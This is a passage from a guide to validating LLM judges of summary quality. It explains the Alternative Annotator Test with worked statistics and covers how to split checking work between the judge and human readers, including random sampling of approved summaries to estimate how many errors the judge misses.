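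In one study, five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The difference may not be the same size for summaries, but "Is this summary useful?" is at least as open to interpretation as "Is this comment toxic?"

### Test the judge against individual readers

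A correlation or an agreement rate doesn't say how good a judge has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a person as the standard. Their test asks whether the judge represents a group of people at least as well as one more member would. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts that they have all rated:

1. Leave out one person.
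2. For each text, check whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people's ratings. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract a small allowance from the person's figure, because human ratings cost more.
5. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
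6. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, three readers give a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it 4. When the evaluator leaves out the reader who gave it 2, the judge's score is closer than that reader's to the other two scores. When the evaluator leaves out either of the other readers, the judge's score and that reader's are equally close to the remaining two.

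The allowance makes the test easier to pass, but a judge can still fail. Suppose the judge does at least as well as a reader on 70% of summaries, the reader does at least as well as the judge on 75%, and the allowance is 15 points. The allowance lowers the reader's 75% to 60%. The judge's 70% is higher than that, but with 100 summaries the difference is not significant (p is about 0.09). Reaching significance would take about 150 summaries, and more after the correction.

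Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten collections of texts and images. At least one model passed on each of nine collections. Different models and prompts may have passed on different collections, so this result doesn't show that any particular judge will pass on nine tasks out of ten.

A judge can also pass the test without ever agreeing with a minority of readers. If it always chooses M4, it agrees with the rest of the group as often as each of the 30 readers who chose M4, and more often than each of the 20 who chose B. Calderon and colleagues suggest changes to the test for tasks where minority opinions matter. The software team could run the test separately for engineers and managers.

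*AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require everyone to rate the same texts, which is useful when busy colleagues can each read only a few. It tests whether the members of a panel agree with each other almost as well when the judge replaces some of the people. About 100 rated texts are often enough. However, if the people hardly agree with each other, a judge can pass without its ratings meaning much. The test also can't detect errors that the judge and the people share, such as when they all overlook M2's false claim.

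### What a judge can take over

A judge model is most useful for narrow questions whose answers a person can check against a passage, and least useful when the answer depends on the reader.

| Part of the evaluation | What the judge can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim check | Find a passage for each claim and flag doubtful ones | Read the flagged claims and settle disputes |
| Required content | Check each item on the list separately | Write the brief and decide doubtful cases |
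| Content units | Match the units in a summary to the experts' list | Write the expert summaries and check a sample of matches |
| Order and wording | Flag summaries that may be hard to follow | Confirm the problem |
| Choice between two acceptable summaries | Estimate a group's preference if it has passed a test with that group | Make the choice in all other cases |
| Effect on readers | Nothing | Read, decide and answer questions |

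People also have to read some of the summaries that the judge approved, because they won't find missed errors if they read only the flagged ones, just false alarms. The evaluator should pick the approved summaries at random, since a sample of unusual days would not show how often the judge misses errors on ordinary days.

Suppose the judge flags 40 of 250 summaries and approves 210. People read all 40 and find that 30 are bad. They also read 42 of the approved summaries and find four bad ones, which suggests about 20 among all 210. The estimated total is 50 bad summaries, or 20% of the 250, and the judge caught 30 of them, or 60%. Counting only the judge's flags would have given a rate of 16%. The estimate is rough, because with four bad summaries in a sample of 42, the judge could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 8 to 46.

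Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence. If people read 60 approved summaries and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 5% of approved summaries are bad. A team that reads one approved summary a week would take more than a year to read 60. It makes sense to read more at the start and after any change to the judge, the summarising model or either prompt. Some faults are too serious to check for only in a sample. If leaving a customer out of the summary could lose the team its largest account, a person should check for that every day.
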